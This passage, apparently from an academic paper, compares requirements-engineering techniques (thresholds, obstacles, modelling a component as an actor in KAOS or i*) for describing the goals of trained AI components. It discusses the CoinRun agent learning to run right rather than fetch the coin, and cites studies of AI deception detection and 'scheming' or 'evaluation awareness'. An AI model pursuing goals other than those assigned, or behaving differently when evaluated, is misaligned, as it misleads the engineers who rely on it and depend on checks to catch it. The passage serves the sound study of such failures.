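In their law-enforcement project, Alrajeh and colleagues specified the trained models by interface and threshold, and Banihashemi and colleagues likewise model only the interface of a neural agent. This works best for a component with a narrow job and an answer that people can check. If people can compare an e-mail reader's records with the messages, they don't need to know its goal. The main weakness is that a threshold covers only the conditions of the test. The CoinRun player could have met a strict threshold on any number of levels with the coin at the end. A single figure can also hide a difference. If a model completes 80% of the tasks with one stated purpose and 60% of an equal number with another, its overall rate is 70%, which doesn't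 show the gap. Someone would have to suspect a difference before anyone measured the two groups separately.

Entering the suspected goal as an obstacle makes the suspicion explicit. "The player moves right wherever the coin is" counts as an obstacle when the domain includes levels where a player who only moves right will miss the coin. It doesn't count if the coin is always at the right-hand end, because moving right then doesn't imply missing it. Once the obstacle is identified, the engineers can test for it, try to repair it by adding some of those levels to the training, and estimate how often the goal fails. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues trained missed the coin in about 41% of the test levels, though some of those misses may have had other causes. This option works best when the suspicion is as specific as it is here.

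Its main weakness is that someone has to think of the suspected goal. Negating "the player gets the coin" and reasoning about coins and walls would not reveal that a network might learn to run right. In the nearest existing practice, Bennaceur and colleagues found obstacles by running their pedestrian detector, but those obstacles were conditions such as fog rather than goals.

Modeling the component as an actor is more ambitious. Van Lamsweerde's anti-models already do this for attackers, and an i* modeler may attribute goals to any actor from the outside. The approach best suits a component with so many possible actions that a list of separate obstacles would be long and incomplete. Engineers can start from one inferred goal and work out which tools would serve it and which checks would block it. In i*, they could also assign the intended goal to the role and the inferred goal to the agent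 that fills it, which would make any mismatch visible.

The main weakness is that the evidence usually fits more than one goal, and neither KAOS nor i* has a standard way to mark a goal as a guess. The problem is worse for language models. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that their beliefs change easily with context and that they readily treat a description of a situation as an instruction to play a role. A goal inferred under one prompt may therefore not hold under another.

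Researchers can also read too much into their own results. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticizes studies of AI "scheming" for describing models in mental terms that the findings do not support. In one example, researchers showed models a transcript and asked whether it came from an evaluation. The models answered correctly more often than chance, and the researchers called this "evaluation awareness". Answering a direct question is rather weak evidence that a model considers whether it is being evaluated when nobody asks. An i* diagram would make this kind of overinterpretation easier, because it uses the same symbol for inferred and assigned goals. Engineers who use inferred goals could record the rival goals they considered, the tests that distinguished between them, and the version of the component they tested. The version matters because a little retraining was enough to change what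 the CoinRun player pursued.

A wrong guess about a component's goals also does more harm than one about an attacker's. A bank can fix a weakness in its website even if no thief has the goals in its anti-model, but engineers depend on a component to do part of the work. If they wrongly infer that it has acquired the goal they assigned, they may remove a check that the system needs.
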